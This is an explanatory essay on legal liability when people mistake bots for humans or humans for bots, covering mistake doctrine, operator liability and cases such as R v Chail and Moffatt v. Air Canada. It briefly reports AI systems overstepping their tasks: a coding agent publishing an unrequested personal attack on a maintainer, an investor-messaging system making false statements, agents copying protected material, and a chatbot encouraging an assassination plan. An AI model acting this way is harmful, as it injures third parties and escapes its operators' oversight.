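# Legal accountability for harms when humans and AI agents cannot be told apart

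## Two kinds of mistaken identity and the people who may answer for them

Legal accountability means that a person or organisation can be punished, or sued for compensation, over harm to somebody else. Courts usually begin by establishing who did what to whom. This is now harder because much of life runs through text, voice and video, and the party at the other end may be a human being or a piece of software. People send money to programs they mistake for lovers or bank clerks, and they also abuse, ignore or block real people they mistake for programs. Either mistake may hurt somebody, and courts and legislatures have to decide who is legally accountable for the harm.

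A bot is software that communicates or acts through an account, a voice or a body in a way a person might. Early bots mostly followed fixed scripts. An AI agent is a newer kind of bot that runs on an AI model and chooses and carries out steps towards a goal with little supervision. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper on the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a person who asks an agent for a holiday. The agent then picks the place, books the flights and hotel, and downloads the boarding passes. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes agents such as OpenClaw that run in the background and send messages for their users through WhatsApp, Slack and Discord. Someone who receives such a message sees a friend's name above it but cannot tell from the name whether the friend wrote it.

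### Who is mistaken, and about what

A person can mistake a bot for a human, or a human for a bot. The victim may make either mistake, and so may the wrongdoer or a third party between them, such as a bank that approves a payment or a platform that hosts the messages. All the examples in the table are invented.

| Who makes which mistake | Fraud | Harassment | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim takes a bot for a human | A widower sends his savings to a chatbot he thinks is a nurse in Lisbon. | A student believes forty classmates are mocking her; one boy's software runs all forty accounts. | A man goes to meet an online friend, who is a bot, and robbers are waiting. |
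| Victim takes a human for a bot | A customer gives her PIN to the bank's "automated assistant"; a thief is typing the replies. | A man confides in a companion app, and a stranger behind it taunts him with his secrets. | A woman ignores death threats as bot spam, and the sender comes to her door. |
| Wrongdoer takes a bot for a human | A swindler spends a week trying to rob a decoy bot. | A man sends months of threats to a singer who is software. | A burglar shoots a "guard" that turns out to be a robot. |
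| Wrongdoer takes a human for a bot | A shopper lies to a "refund bot" for money; a clerk reads the lies and pays. | A bored user torments a "support bot" that is a trainee on her first day. | A drunk shoves a "robot" off a stage and injures the actor in the costume. |
| Third party takes a bot for a human | A bank's phone check accepts a cloned voice and releases the money. | A platform leaves up a swarm of abusive bots as ordinary users. | Police storm a house after a synthetic voice reports a hostage. |
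| Third party takes a human for a bot | A bank's bot filter locks out a customer who is trying to report a theft. | A platform deletes a victim's complaints as automated spam. | An emergency line drops a real caller as a robocall. |

A victim's mistake is usually how the harm comes about, and often the wrongdoer has arranged it. A wrongdoer's own mistake bears on guilt and can count for or against them. The man who threatens a software singer meant to frighten a person but frightened nobody, while the user who torments the trainee may have hurt a person without meaning to hurt anyone. Banks and platforms seldom want any harm, and the argument is over how much checking they owed.

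In real cases, a human and an agent may share one account. If the human writes the first message and the agent writes the next forty, "human" and "bot" are each partly right. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) treats human and machine contributions in such systems as irreducibly entangled. Yao is more hopeful and classifies each stage of an interaction separately instead of labelling the whole incident. That seems the better way to handle a shared account, provided someone kept a record of the stages.

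### The people and organisations who may be liable

The first person who may be liable is the one who acted, for example by typing the threat, making the call or throwing the punch. Using software to do it changes little where the intent is clear. Hörnle (2024), in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, treats a robot used by a criminal as a tool, like a gun, but adds that some offences may by definition require the offender to use their own body.

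The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent running and can stop it. The operator is often also the wrongdoer, but not when an agent takes a harmful step that nobody ordered. This reportedly happened in February 2026, when a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer in a post its operator had not read.

The operator uses an AI model or product built by a developer, but "developer" is shorthand for a chain of firms. According to the Law Commission, one company may collect the training data, another train the model, a third adapt it to a particular task and a fourth build the surrounding software, perhaps all in different countries. Each has some influence over what the finished agent does, and it is unclear which of them owes a duty of care to a stranger the agent harms.

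Three intermediaries may also have to answer for the harm. A platform hosts the accounts and carries the messages, and a payment firm, such as a bank, moves the money. A credential issuer would provide personhood credentials, which are digital proof that an account holder is a real person but don't reveal who. If an issuer gave one to a fraudster's bot, everyone who relied on it would mistake the bot for a human.

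The agent itself is not on the list because AI systems lack legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and bear duties. Human beings and companies have it, so a company can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. The Law Commission concludes that nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, so a claimant or prosecutor must find a person or company who answers for it. American law also denies AI systems legal personality, and Mukherjee and Chang describe AI under it as "mere property".

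Several American states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, including Idaho in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for artificial intelligence, land, weather or plants. Tennessee followed in April 2026. According to a summary by the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, its code now excludes software and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person". *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported in September that a Kentucky legislator, Adrielle Camuel, was introducing a bill that would also stop anyone from using AI as a shield against criminal liability. Much of the motive for these measures is accountability. The sponsor of an Oklahoma bill, for example, wanted to prevent companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", according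 to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

These statutes settle less than their sponsors hope, because they rule out only the AI system itself, which no court was treating as a defendant anyway, and do not determine which of the other possible defendants is liable. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a survey of the bills, similarly objects that the law already has ways to hold several parties responsible and that a ban on AI personhood does not make any of them clearer. California's AB 316 comes closer to addressing the problem. Yao explains that it bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading the system's autonomy as a standalone defence.

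Sources disagree about whether harm involving AI can leave no one liable. The Law Commission warns of "liability gaps", harms for which no person or company is liable, but does not assume that they will be common or that every gap needs filling; plenty of harm between humans also goes without a remedy. Mukherjee and Chang are more pessimistic. They imagine a user who asks an agent for a market report, and the agent launches further agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. The user gave a lawful, general instruction, did not know about the copying and could not supervise it, and the developer can point to the product's many lawful uses. On the other side, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026), by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group, how English law applies to AI harms that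 nobody intended. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind that statement, reports its broadly reassuring conclusion that existing law can cope. The two sides disagree partly because they consider different legal doctrines. Carelessness is enough for many English civil claims, whereas the user in the copying example escapes liability because the rules at issue require a deliberate act, knowledge or control.

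### What a court has to find

In a criminal case, which can end in punishment, the prosecution (normally the state) must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the injured person, who usually wants compensation, need only show that the claim is more likely true than not, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities. Suppose the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that a man wrote a threatening message himself and 30 per cent likely that his agent produced it unprompted. A civil court should find that he wrote it, but a criminal court should acquit him of any offence that depends on his having written it.

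Most crimes also require *mens rea*, a particular state of mind in the accused. The Congressional Research Service's overview *Mens Rea* notes that American federal law uses dozens of terms for these states of mind and often leaves them undefined. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* of 1962, a template for state legislatures, reduces them to purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence, in descending order of blame. Pennsylvania is one state that enacted a version.

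An operator whose sales agent tells elderly customers that it is a doctor could have any of these states of mind.

- He acts with purpose if he set the agent up in order that they should believe it.
- He acts with knowledge if he would prefer honest sales but is aware that the agent tells the lie on practically every call, and leaves it running.
- Recklessness is being aware of a serious and unjustified risk and taking it anyway: he saw the lie in testing, realised that it might recur, and launched.
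- Negligence is failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. He never tested the agent and the danger never occurred to him, though it should have.

Only the human's state of mind counts here. The Law Commission gives the example of a company that leaves all its messages to investors to an AI system, which learns that false statements sell more and begins to make them. No employee reads the messages. English law makes it an offence to mislead investors knowingly or recklessly. The company did not know of the statements, and to prove recklessness a prosecutor would have to show that it was aware they might be false and that it was unreasonable to take that risk. A company's state of mind also generally has to come from a human within it. The Commission thinks a conviction may be hard to get. That may be too generous to the company, since the Commission also says that AI systems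 "routinely" produce false information, and a firm that had read this could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. The company could still argue that knowing about this general tendency did not make it aware of the specific danger, and that it had tested the system well enough to make the risk reasonable.

In a civil negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused foreseeable harm. A defendant who took reasonable care is therefore not liable, however severe the harm. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that passes an enormous number of tests and then injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. The harm may well count as foreseeable, but if the makers took every reasonable precaution, they did not breach their duty.

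Strict liability removes that way out because it does not depend on fault. English law imposes it on producers of defective goods under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so the infant's family might succeed by showing that the robot was defective. Whittaker notes that the Act currently covers AI inside a physical product, but that pure software is unlikely to qualify as "goods". Someone harmed by a robot may therefore have a claim that someone harmed by a chatbot lacks. Strict liability also applies to some regulatory crimes.

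Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone else. In the standard case, an employer pays for an employee's wrong at work without being personally at fault. Whittaker explains that in English law the "someone else" must be a legal person, which an AI agent is not. An employer can therefore be vicariously liable for a clerk who misuses an AI agent, but not for the agent itself, even if it answers customers all day as an employee might. Holding the operator liable for what an agent does on its own would require a different rule.

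### Being mistaken and being unsure

A mistaken person holds a false belief, while an unsure person knows they have no settled belief. In everyday speech, either might say they "couldn't tell", but the law treats them differently, often less favorably for the person who was unsure.

In a hypothetical case, two men each send many abusive messages to the same teenager's account. The first is certain that the account is a bot. The second thinks it probably is, but realises that it might be a child and continues anyway. *§ 12.04 Model Penal Code*, a treatise chapter, explains that under the Code a mistake of fact is a defence only if it negates the mental state that the offence requires. If the offence requires recklessness about whether a person will suffer, the first man has a defence, provided the court believes that he was unaware of the risk. The second man does not, because he was aware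 of the risk and took it. If negligence is enough, the first man may be guilty too, since a reasonable person might have checked. If the offence requires knowledge that the target is human, even the second man may not be guilty.

The victim's doubts also matter. Under the rule of contributory negligence, English courts can reduce damages where a claimant's own carelessness contributed to the harm. The Taskforce's statement, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, says that contributory negligence "can reduce but not extinguish liability". A customer who half suspected that the adviser was a fake but paid anyway might recover less from a careless bank than one who suspected nothing.

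As more people learn that any account may be a bot and any supposed bot may be a person, fewer are likely to be honestly certain which they are dealing with. That would weaken wrongdoers' excuses, but it would also strengthen the argument by banks and platforms that the victim should have known better.

### Five positions

Lawyers and policymakers who want to assign responsibility for these harms can take one of five positions, or combine them:

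1. Ordinary mistake doctrine: courts should judge a person who confuses a human with a bot by the criminal law's existing rules on false belief.
2. Operator liability: whoever sets an agent running should answer for the harm it does, whether or not they foresaw the particular act.
3. Disclosure duties: the law should require that people be told when they are dealing with a machine.
4. Impersonation and fraud law: the state should punish the false identity and the deceit, whether a human or a bot carried them out.
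5. Personhood credentials: people should be able to prove online that they are human without revealing who they are, so that others need not guess.

These positions differ on several questions of fact. A duty to label bots adds little if people can reliably spot them, and otherwise helps only when people notice the label and act on it. Mistake doctrine and operator liability both depend on evidence of who or what acted, and a deceiver can destroy or fake that evidence. A judgment against a fraudster whom nobody can find pays the victim nothing, so someone has to decide whether the victim, the bank, the platform or another firm within the law's reach should bear the loss.

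## The case for relying on the ordinary criminal law of mistake

Criminal courts have long had to decide whether a mistake clears a defendant, as when a hunter shoots a man he took for a deer or a traveller walks off with a stranger's suitcase by mistake. Lawyers who would rely on the existing law argue that mistaking a human for a bot, or a bot for a human, is the same kind of mistake. A court has to determine what the defendant believed and which state of mind the offence requires, and it can do both without a special rule about machines.

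### When a false belief is a defence

Section 2.04 of the *Model Penal Code* makes a mistake of fact a defence if it rules out the required state of mind. The section adds a qualification that becomes important with robots. A defendant loses the defence if he would have been guilty of another offence had the facts been as he supposed, but the court may convict him only at the grade of that other offence. If a state punishes breaking into a home more severely than breaking into a shop, a burglar who breaks into a home that he took for a shop is still guilty, but only at the grade for shops.

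Jurisdictions disagree about whether a mistake must be reasonable to help the defendant. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Report 3 First Draft Mistake Deliberate Ignorance Intoxication* proposed that any mistake, reasonable or not, should be able to rule out purpose or knowledge. The case summary in Justia's *State of New Jersey v. Ronald Sexton* reads the Model Penal Code in much the same way, and adds that in most states the prosecution must disprove a claimed mistake beyond reasonable doubt. New Jersey's own rule, in the text of Justia's *2024 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2024), is stricter on its face, because the defendant must have reached the mistaken conclusion reasonably. Australia's criminal code takes a middle position. According to guidance from the Attorney-General's Department, the court may consider whether a belief was reasonable when it decides whether the defendant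 actually held it. Jurors probably reason this way anyway, and would doubt a man who said he took a weeping woman for a robot unless he could explain the mistake.

### A human taken for a robot

Suppose a warehouse uses humanoid robots, and a worker who resents them drives a forklift over what looks like a robot stopped in the aisle. The figure is a technician in a motion-capture suit, and she dies. The Code's homicide provisions, which Open Casebook's *Appendix* reprints, apply to anyone who causes the death of another human being. Unless the legislature plainly meant otherwise, the state of mind an offence requires applies to every element. The prosecutor must therefore prove that the worker had the required state of mind both about the victim being human and about her death. A court could start with the most serious charge and work down.

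1. Murder normally requires purpose or knowledge. The worker meant to wreck a machine, so he neither wanted to kill a human being nor knew that he was doing it. The Code would treat him as knowing if he was aware of a high probability that somebody was in the suit, unless he actually believed that nobody was.
2. Manslaughter requires recklessness. He is guilty if he had heard that technicians were testing suits in the building, realised that this might be one of them, and drove on. If he showed extreme indifference to human life, the same recklessness makes the killing murder.
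3. Negligent homicide covers the case where the danger never occurred to him but should have. Ordinary carelessness is not enough, since his failure to see the risk has to be a gross deviation from reasonable care. If the suit was convincing and nobody had told him about the technicians, he may not be guilty even of this.
4. Property damage is what remains. On the facts as he supposed them, he was destroying his employer's robot, which is a crime, so section 2.04 denies him a complete defence. It also limits his conviction to the grade of the property offence. Had the robot been his own, a blameless mistake would have cleared him altogether.

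In the fourth result, the court grades the crime as vandalism even though a woman died. The argument for this is that punishment should follow what the worker chose to do, which was vandalism, though the result may look grotesque. Her family can still bring a civil claim, and may need to prove only ordinary carelessness.

Under section 2.08, a defendant who was too drunk to notice a risk he would have noticed sober still counts as reckless. A drunk man who shoves a "robot" off a stage and kills the actor inside could therefore be guilty of manslaughter even if he never suspected that it was a person.

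### A robot taken for a human

In the reverse case, a burglar shoots what he believes is a human security guard, but the guard is a robot. He has killed nobody, so he cannot be guilty of murder. Mamak (2024), in *Robotics, AI and Criminal Law*, argues that such an attack may still be punishable as an impossible attempt, meaning an attempt at a crime that cannot succeed because the facts are not as the person believes. The burglar decided to kill a human being and did everything he thought necessary. The only reason nobody died is that the guard was a machine, for which he deserves no credit.

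Section 5.01 of the *Model Penal Code* leads to the same answer. A person is guilty of an attempt if he acts with the purpose of causing the forbidden result, or believing it will follow without further action from him. Under the official explanatory note, impossibility is no defence, and the defendant's guilt depends on the circumstances as he believed them to be. If the burglar fired in order to kill the guard, he is guilty of attempted murder.

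Proving that a defendant meant to kill a person may be difficult. A bullet hole in a robot is equally consistent with an attempt to kill a guard and an attempt to disable a machine, so the prosecutor will need other evidence, such as a shout of "drop the gun" or a message to an accomplice about the man on the night shift. The rule also generally doesn't cover a man who thinks his target is probably a robot but might be a person. An attempt generally requires purpose, or a belief that the result will follow, and he neither aims to kill a person nor believes that he will.

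The table assumes that the attacker sets out to destroy the target and that any robot belongs to somebody else.

| What the attacker believes | If the target is a human, who dies | If the target is a robot |
|---|---|---|
| It is a robot, and he has good reason to think so | No homicide offence beyond the grade of property damage | Property damage |
| It is a robot, but he is grossly careless in thinking so | Negligent homicide | Property damage |
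| It may well be a human, and he goes ahead | Manslaughter, or murder if he shows extreme indifference to life | Property damage; an attempted homicide would be hard to establish |
| It is a human, and he means to kill | Murder | Attempted murder |

Mamak also considers a case that involves no mistake. According to the extended mind thesis in philosophy, the things a person thinks with can be part of that person's mind. If a robot were part of somebody in this way, an attack on it would also be an attack on a human, even if the attacker knew he was hitting a machine. A court would need a new account of where a person's body and mind end before it could convict on that basis, whereas it can convict the burglar under the existing law of attempt.

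### Mistaken self-defence

People also make mistakes about danger. Under section 3.04, a person may use force if he believes it is immediately necessary to protect himself against another person's unlawful force. He may use deadly force only against a grave threat, such as death or serious injury. Here too, his belief counts even if it is false. But under section 3.09, if he was reckless or negligent in forming the belief, he cannot rely on it against a charge for which recklessness or negligence is sufficient.

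Suppose a man answers the telephone and hears his daughter warn him that the stranger walking up the drive has a gun and is coming to kill him. He shoots the stranger dead. The voice belonged to a bot, and the stranger was a courier. The man killed on purpose, which would be murder without a defence, but the murder charge fails because he believed he had to shoot to save his life. He is guilty of manslaughter if he realised that the call might well be fake and fired without checking, and of negligent homicide if he was grossly careless not to realise it. The more jurors have heard about cloned voices, the readier they may be to find that he should have known. Whoever arranged the call can still be held liable.

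The law is less clear when the attacker is a machine. Hörnle's chapter in the volume edited by Gless and Whalen-Bridge leaves open whether the law of self-defence requires a human attacker, and gives the example of somebody who shoots down an expensive drone to stop it taking pictures. German law does not require self-defence to be proportionate, so if a drone can be an attacker, he may destroy it to protect a fairly minor interest. Otherwise, he has to argue that he chose the lesser evil, and the price of the drone counts against him.

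The Model Penal Code also has a lesser-evil defence, in section 3.02, which should readily cover a person who smashes a robot to avoid a broken skull. Someone who cannot tell whether an attacker is a person or a machine would therefore usually have a defence in either case. For lesser threats, such as the drone with its camera, the difference may matter a good deal.

### Mistakes caused by mental illness

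Psychosis can make someone believe that a human is a robot, just as a convincing costume can. Two severely mentally ill men might each kill a neighbour. The first is convinced that a robot has replaced his neighbour. The second knows that his neighbour is human but believes that his chatbot is an angel that has ordered the killing.

Section 4.02 allows evidence of mental illness whenever it helps to show whether the defendant had the state of mind that the offence requires. The first man can use such evidence to show that he did not know he was killing a human being, and so lacked the knowledge that murder requires. The second man made no mistake about any element of the crime, so he needs section 4.01, the Code's insanity defence, which excuses a person who, because of mental illness, lacks substantial capacity to appreciate that his conduct is wrong or to obey the law. This makes the law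 of mistake a poor substitute for an insanity defence. In a state that had the first rule but not the second, only the man who thought his victim was a robot would have an answer to the murder charge, though the other might be just as ill.

An English case comes close to the second man's position. On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer at Windsor Castle found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, carrying a loaded crossbow. Chail told the officer he had come to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to "Sarai", a chatbot companion he had created on the Replika app. When he told the chatbot he was an assassin, it said it did not think he was mad, and when he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, it reassured him. One psychiatrist thought Chail was particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given him. Another, instructed by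 the prosecution, thought it might have reinforced his intentions.

In the sentencing remarks in *R v Chail*, the judge accepted that Chail had become psychotic by the day of the offence (Hilliard, 2023). Chail believed that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot and would be united with her after death. He was badly mistaken about the chatbot but not about his victim. The judge found Chail's responsibility "still significant". Chail had conceived the plan earlier in 2021, when he was not psychotic, and had bought the crossbow in November, some weeks before he joined the app.

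Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, beginning in hospital, with a further five years on licence. He reduced the sentence for each of the three offences by about a sixth for mental disorder, taking the sentence for the main offence from 80 months to 66 before the discount for a guilty plea. He made no separate reduction for the bot's encouragement. Because Chail pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether he had a defence, so the case is limited as a precedent. It does show a judge treating a bot's encouragement as part of the background to a man's decision while still holding the man responsible for it. Chail also told the police that he gave up when he remembered the bot, Sarai, saying that his purpose was to live.

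### What the decoy cases decided

The law of impossible attempts comes up more often with police decoys than with robot guards, because a decoy works only if the suspect is mistaken. Terre des Hommes, a Dutch children's organisation, developed an AI decoy called Sweetie, which poses as a girl in chatrooms. When a suspect approaches it, Sweetie can save the conversation and help the police trace him. The conversation endangers no child, but a court that judged the suspect on the facts as he believed them would not accept that as a defence.

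Dutch law did not work like that at the time. Researchers from Leiden and Tilburg compared 19 countries, and Leiden University's *Use of virtual girl 'Sweetie' to fight child abuse problematic* reported that a conviction was much less likely in the Netherlands than in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom or Australia. A proposed reform, Computercrime III, would have allowed people to pose as minors to catch adults who arrange to meet children for sex. Bart Schermer, commenting on the research, pointed out that the proposal covered only this kind of grooming and that using Sweetie more widely would require changes to other offences. He also urged care with luring, because a suspect's intentions may differ from what the police suppose.

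The difficulties with Sweetie suggest that existing doctrine is not enough everywhere. Courts in two countries may agree about what a suspect believed and still reach different verdicts, if one country punishes him for what he thought he was doing and the other requires a real child. A legislature that relies on the law of mistake has to check that its offences, or its general law of attempt, make the defendant's belief decisive.

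Courts in Canada and England have both heard cases in which men claimed they never believed they were talking to a child. In Ontario, a detective posing as a 14-year-old girl called Sasha exchanged hundreds of messages with Mark Marshman, aged 60, over about seven weeks. The detective also sent an AI-generated picture of himself as a girl. Marshman testified that he thought he was role-playing with another adult, and the trial judge acquitted him. The appeal court overturned the acquittals in *R. v. Marshman*, with reasons given by Trotter (2026).

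Some of the charges concerned the sexual content of what he had written. The test for those was objective, so it made no difference whether he wrote it as a fantasy, as a joke or in earnest. For child luring, the prosecution had to prove that he believed Sasha was under age. Canadian law also bars a defendant from relying on a mistaken belief that the other person was old enough unless he took reasonable steps to find out. A defendant who did not take such steps is not automatically guilty, because the prosecution must still prove what he believed. The Supreme Court of Canada had already struck down a rule presuming that a defendant believed the age he was given.

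In a police sting, that belief can be knowledge or wilful blindness, but recklessness is not enough. A person is wilfully blind if he is suspicious enough to see that he should ask but deliberately does not. Sasha gave her age as 14 in her first message and six more times, and Marshman never asked about it. He told the police that he had not been one hundred per cent sure she was under age, and that on the way to meet her he had wondered whether she might be. Trotter held that this proved wilful blindness and entered findings of guilt, but sent the case back for a trial on entrapment and sentence.

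Marshman had explained his doubts by saying that some of Sasha's language seemed wrong for her age and that her photographs did not appear to show the same person. A suspect who claims he mistook a real child for a chatbot is likely to point to similar oddities. The reasoning in *Marshman* suggests these will not help him much if he noticed them, kept wondering and deliberately avoided finding out.

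In the English case, an undercover officer posed as the mother of a ten-year-old girl, and Joseph Hopkinson travelled to meet them both. The girl was invented and never sent a message. Hopkinson pleaded guilty to arranging a child sex offence, then tried to appeal on the ground that it had all been fantasy. Andrews (2026), in *R v Joseph Hopkinson*, rejected the application. Nobody disputed that an honest fantasy would have been an answer to the charge, and his solicitor had advised that a trial would depend on whether the jury believed that account. The court thought it fanciful that any jury would believe it, given his messages and his journey. His barrister had also warned him that arranging to delete accounts suggested he had something to hide. A jury could therefore have convicted him even while accepting that the child never existed.

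Openly artificial chatbots raise a different problem. In March 2026, three Dutch members of parliament questioned the government about bots that pose as children for sexual conversation (Becker, Martens and colleagues, 2026, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*). The justice minister, Van Weel, condemned the bots but replied that neither making one nor merely having a sexual conversation with one is an offence in itself. A user may still commit an offence, for example by asking the bot for advice on how to abuse a child or having it produce child sexual abuse material. Van Weel cited a Rotterdam case from October 2025, in which a court convicted a man of preparing to abuse his nephew because he had used a chatbot mainly to learn how to groom the boy. The minister saw no need for a separate offence.

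The Dutch position fits mistake doctrine, since a user who knows that he is talking to software is not trying to reach a child. But it also gives a man caught by Sweetie, or by a detective pretending to be Sasha, a motive to claim that he thought he was using one of these bots. If a jury believes him, it will find that he was not attempting to do anything to a child. The prosecutor's best reply is the sort of evidence that defeated Hopkinson, because a man who takes a train to a meeting probably expects to meet a person.

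### Threats to fifty accounts

Threats raise the same issue, and such cases will probably become common, since abusive messages are easy to send and the sender often has no idea who will read them. The leading American case is *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023; opinions on FindLaw). Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a local singer he had never met, some of them imagining her death, and opened a new account each time she blocked him. Colorado's courts convicted him because a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening. The Supreme Court set the judgment aside because the constitutional protection of free speech requires a state to prove that the sender had some awareness of how his words might be taken. Otherwise, people might avoid lawful speech for fear of misjudging whether it was lawful. Recklessness is enough, meaning that the sender consciously disregarded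 a substantial risk that others would view his messages as threatening violence.

The UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* explains this as awareness that others could regard the statements as threatening. The case did not involve bots, but the test can be applied to them. A sender who is certain that only software will receive his message lacks this awareness, but one who suspects that a person may be reading has it if he also understands that the person could find his words threatening.

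Suppose a user quarrels with fifty accounts and thinks each is 80 per cent likely to be a bot. He sends every one a threat to burn down the owner's house. By his own estimate, he should expect to reach about ten people.

If a court takes the accounts one at a time, he can truthfully say he thought each was probably a bot, but he also knew it might be a person, so he was unsure rather than mistaken. A one-in-five chance of terrifying a stranger is a substantial risk, and taking it is unjustified because he loses nothing of value by not sending the threat. He is therefore reckless towards each person he reaches.

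He might even have acted knowingly. Under the Model Penal Code, a person knows that his conduct will have a result if he is aware that the result is practically certain. If the accounts are independent, the chance that all fifty are bots is 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000, so he is practically certain to threaten somebody, though he does not know whom. A prosecutor could argue that he knew if the law treats the whole campaign as one offence, but if each victim is a separate charge, the chance that a given account belongs to a person is still 20 per cent, which supports only recklessness.

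The calculation changes if the accounts are connected, for example, if one company runs all fifty and uses either humans for every account or bots for every account. The user would still reach ten people on average, but there is now an 80 per cent chance that he reaches nobody, so he can no longer be practically certain of threatening anyone. He is still reckless, because he took a one-in-five chance of threatening fifty people at once.

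What the user wanted may also matter. Another user could make the same estimate but hope that some of the accounts are human, since a bot cannot be frightened. Under section 2.02, hoping that a circumstance exists is enough to act purposely with respect to it. This second user cannot claim that he didn't care whether the accounts were human, and a prosecutor might add attempt charges for the threats he sent to bots.

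Recklessness was not enough for luring in the *Marshman* case, so the first user's 20 per cent estimate would not have been enough either, unless he had also avoided finding out. The same doubt can therefore support a conviction for one offence but not for another. This is a drawback of leaving the problem to existing law, although each legislature can change the state of mind that an offence requires without writing a rule about bots.

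### If almost every account is a bot

All these answers depend on how common bots are. If nearly every stranger online is software, it becomes reasonable to assume that any particular stranger is, and a person who acts on a reasonable assumption is not negligent. He may not be reckless either, because recklessness requires ignoring a substantial risk, and the risk that the stranger is human may be too small. The law of mistake would then excuse more and more abuse of real people, especially where bots had driven out most of the humans. The victims would lose protection because of what other people's software had done. Defendants could also lie more easily about what they had believed, and in most American states the prosecution would have to prove that they were lying.

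The best reply is that a court considers why the defendant took the risk as well as how large it was. Someone who threatens to burn down a house has no good reason for taking the risk, unlike someone who deletes an unread message because it is probably spam. When conduct has no value, even a small chance of hurting a person may be enough for liability. The number of threats also matters. If only one account in a thousand is human, a user who threatens fifty accounts will probably reach nobody. But if he has an AI agent send 100,000 threats, he should expect to reach a hundred people, and he would struggle to argue that the risk was insubstantial.

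Legislatures could also deny the defence "I thought it was a bot" to anyone who took no reasonable steps to find out, as Canada has done for mistakes about age. The steps required should depend on how well people can detect bots, but the easiest way to avoid threatening a human is not to make threats at all.

This reply is convincing for deliberate abuse, where the defendant can stop. It is much weaker for people whose work requires them to sort humans from bots. An emergency line flooded with automated calls needs some way to drop them, or real callers will wait too long. Sooner or later it will drop a real caller, who may die. A call-taker who honestly and reasonably took the voice for a recording has committed no crime of recklessness or negligence, and it would be unjust to punish her. But somebody chose the filter, decided how many real callers it could reject, and could have paid for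 a second check. The law of mistake addresses what the call-taker believed, so whether the organisation should answer for its choice depends on duties found outside that law.

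## The case for holding whoever runs the agent responsible

The organisation that chose the emergency line's filter may be liable even though its call-taker is not. Supporters of operator liability apply the same reasoning to AI agents. The operator sets the agent running, benefits from its work and can stop it, so the operator should answer for the harm the agent does, whether the victim took it for a human or an AI. For example, an insurer might use clerks to answer customers' online chats by day and software by night. A customer who loses money because of a wrong answer should be able to claim against the insurer without first finding out whether a clerk or the software wrote it.

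Existing law already gives courts some ways to hold the operator responsible. They can treat the agent as the operator's tool, borrow the rules that apply to human agents, or find the operator careless in setting up or supervising the software. They can also hold the developer liable for a defective product.

### Answering for what an agent says

Someone who programs a bot to send threats has sent them himself, just as if he had used a typewriter. This reasoning is less convincing when the agent produces a statement that nobody planned, because the agent, unlike a typewriter, generated the words.

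Agency law covers unplanned statements made by one person (the agent) while acting for another (the principal). The agent's promises bind the principal if the principal authorised them or led outsiders to think it had. If a sales assistant offers a discount, the shop cannot disown it merely because the manager had privately forbidden discounts. Software is not strictly an agent in this sense because it is not a legal person, but a court can reason by analogy.

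The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay. According to another page of its site, it did not give the reduction after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled for Moffatt.

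Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it thought amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it was liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which somebody reasonably relies. Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. He received about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning does not depend on whether Moffatt knew he was talking to software.

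In the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 2026 statement, Lavy and colleagues take a similar view of English law. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, they think a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements on a business's website as made by or for that business. But someone who merely passes on text as AI output, without any knowledge or belief about the subject, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. The statement is guidance and does not bind the courts (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

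English law still treats the insurer's clerk and its software differently, because vicarious liability covers only the clerk. If the software gave the answer, the customer must show that the insurer itself was careless or bring her claim on another basis, such as contract. If she can't tell which of them answered, she doesn't know what she has to prove, even though operator liability was supposed to make that distinction irrelevant.

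A legislature could close this gap by making operators liable for an agent's acts whenever they would have been liable for the same acts by an employee. Courts would then need a way to decide when an agent's act counts as negligent. They could ask whether a competent clerk would have given the same answer. That test is workable when the agent answers questions in a chat window, but much less so when it does tasks that no clerk has done.

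### Carelessness in setting up and supervising an agent

Software cannot be negligent, so a negligence claim has to concern what people did. Lavy and colleagues suggest that courts should focus on careless decisions in design, testing and deployment that allowed the harmful output. An operator's careless decisions could involve the choice of model, the instructions, the accounts and money the agent can access, and how often anyone checks on it. An operator who lets an agent publish posts he has not read, as reportedly happened in the February 2026 attack on a software maintainer, would have to justify that choice.

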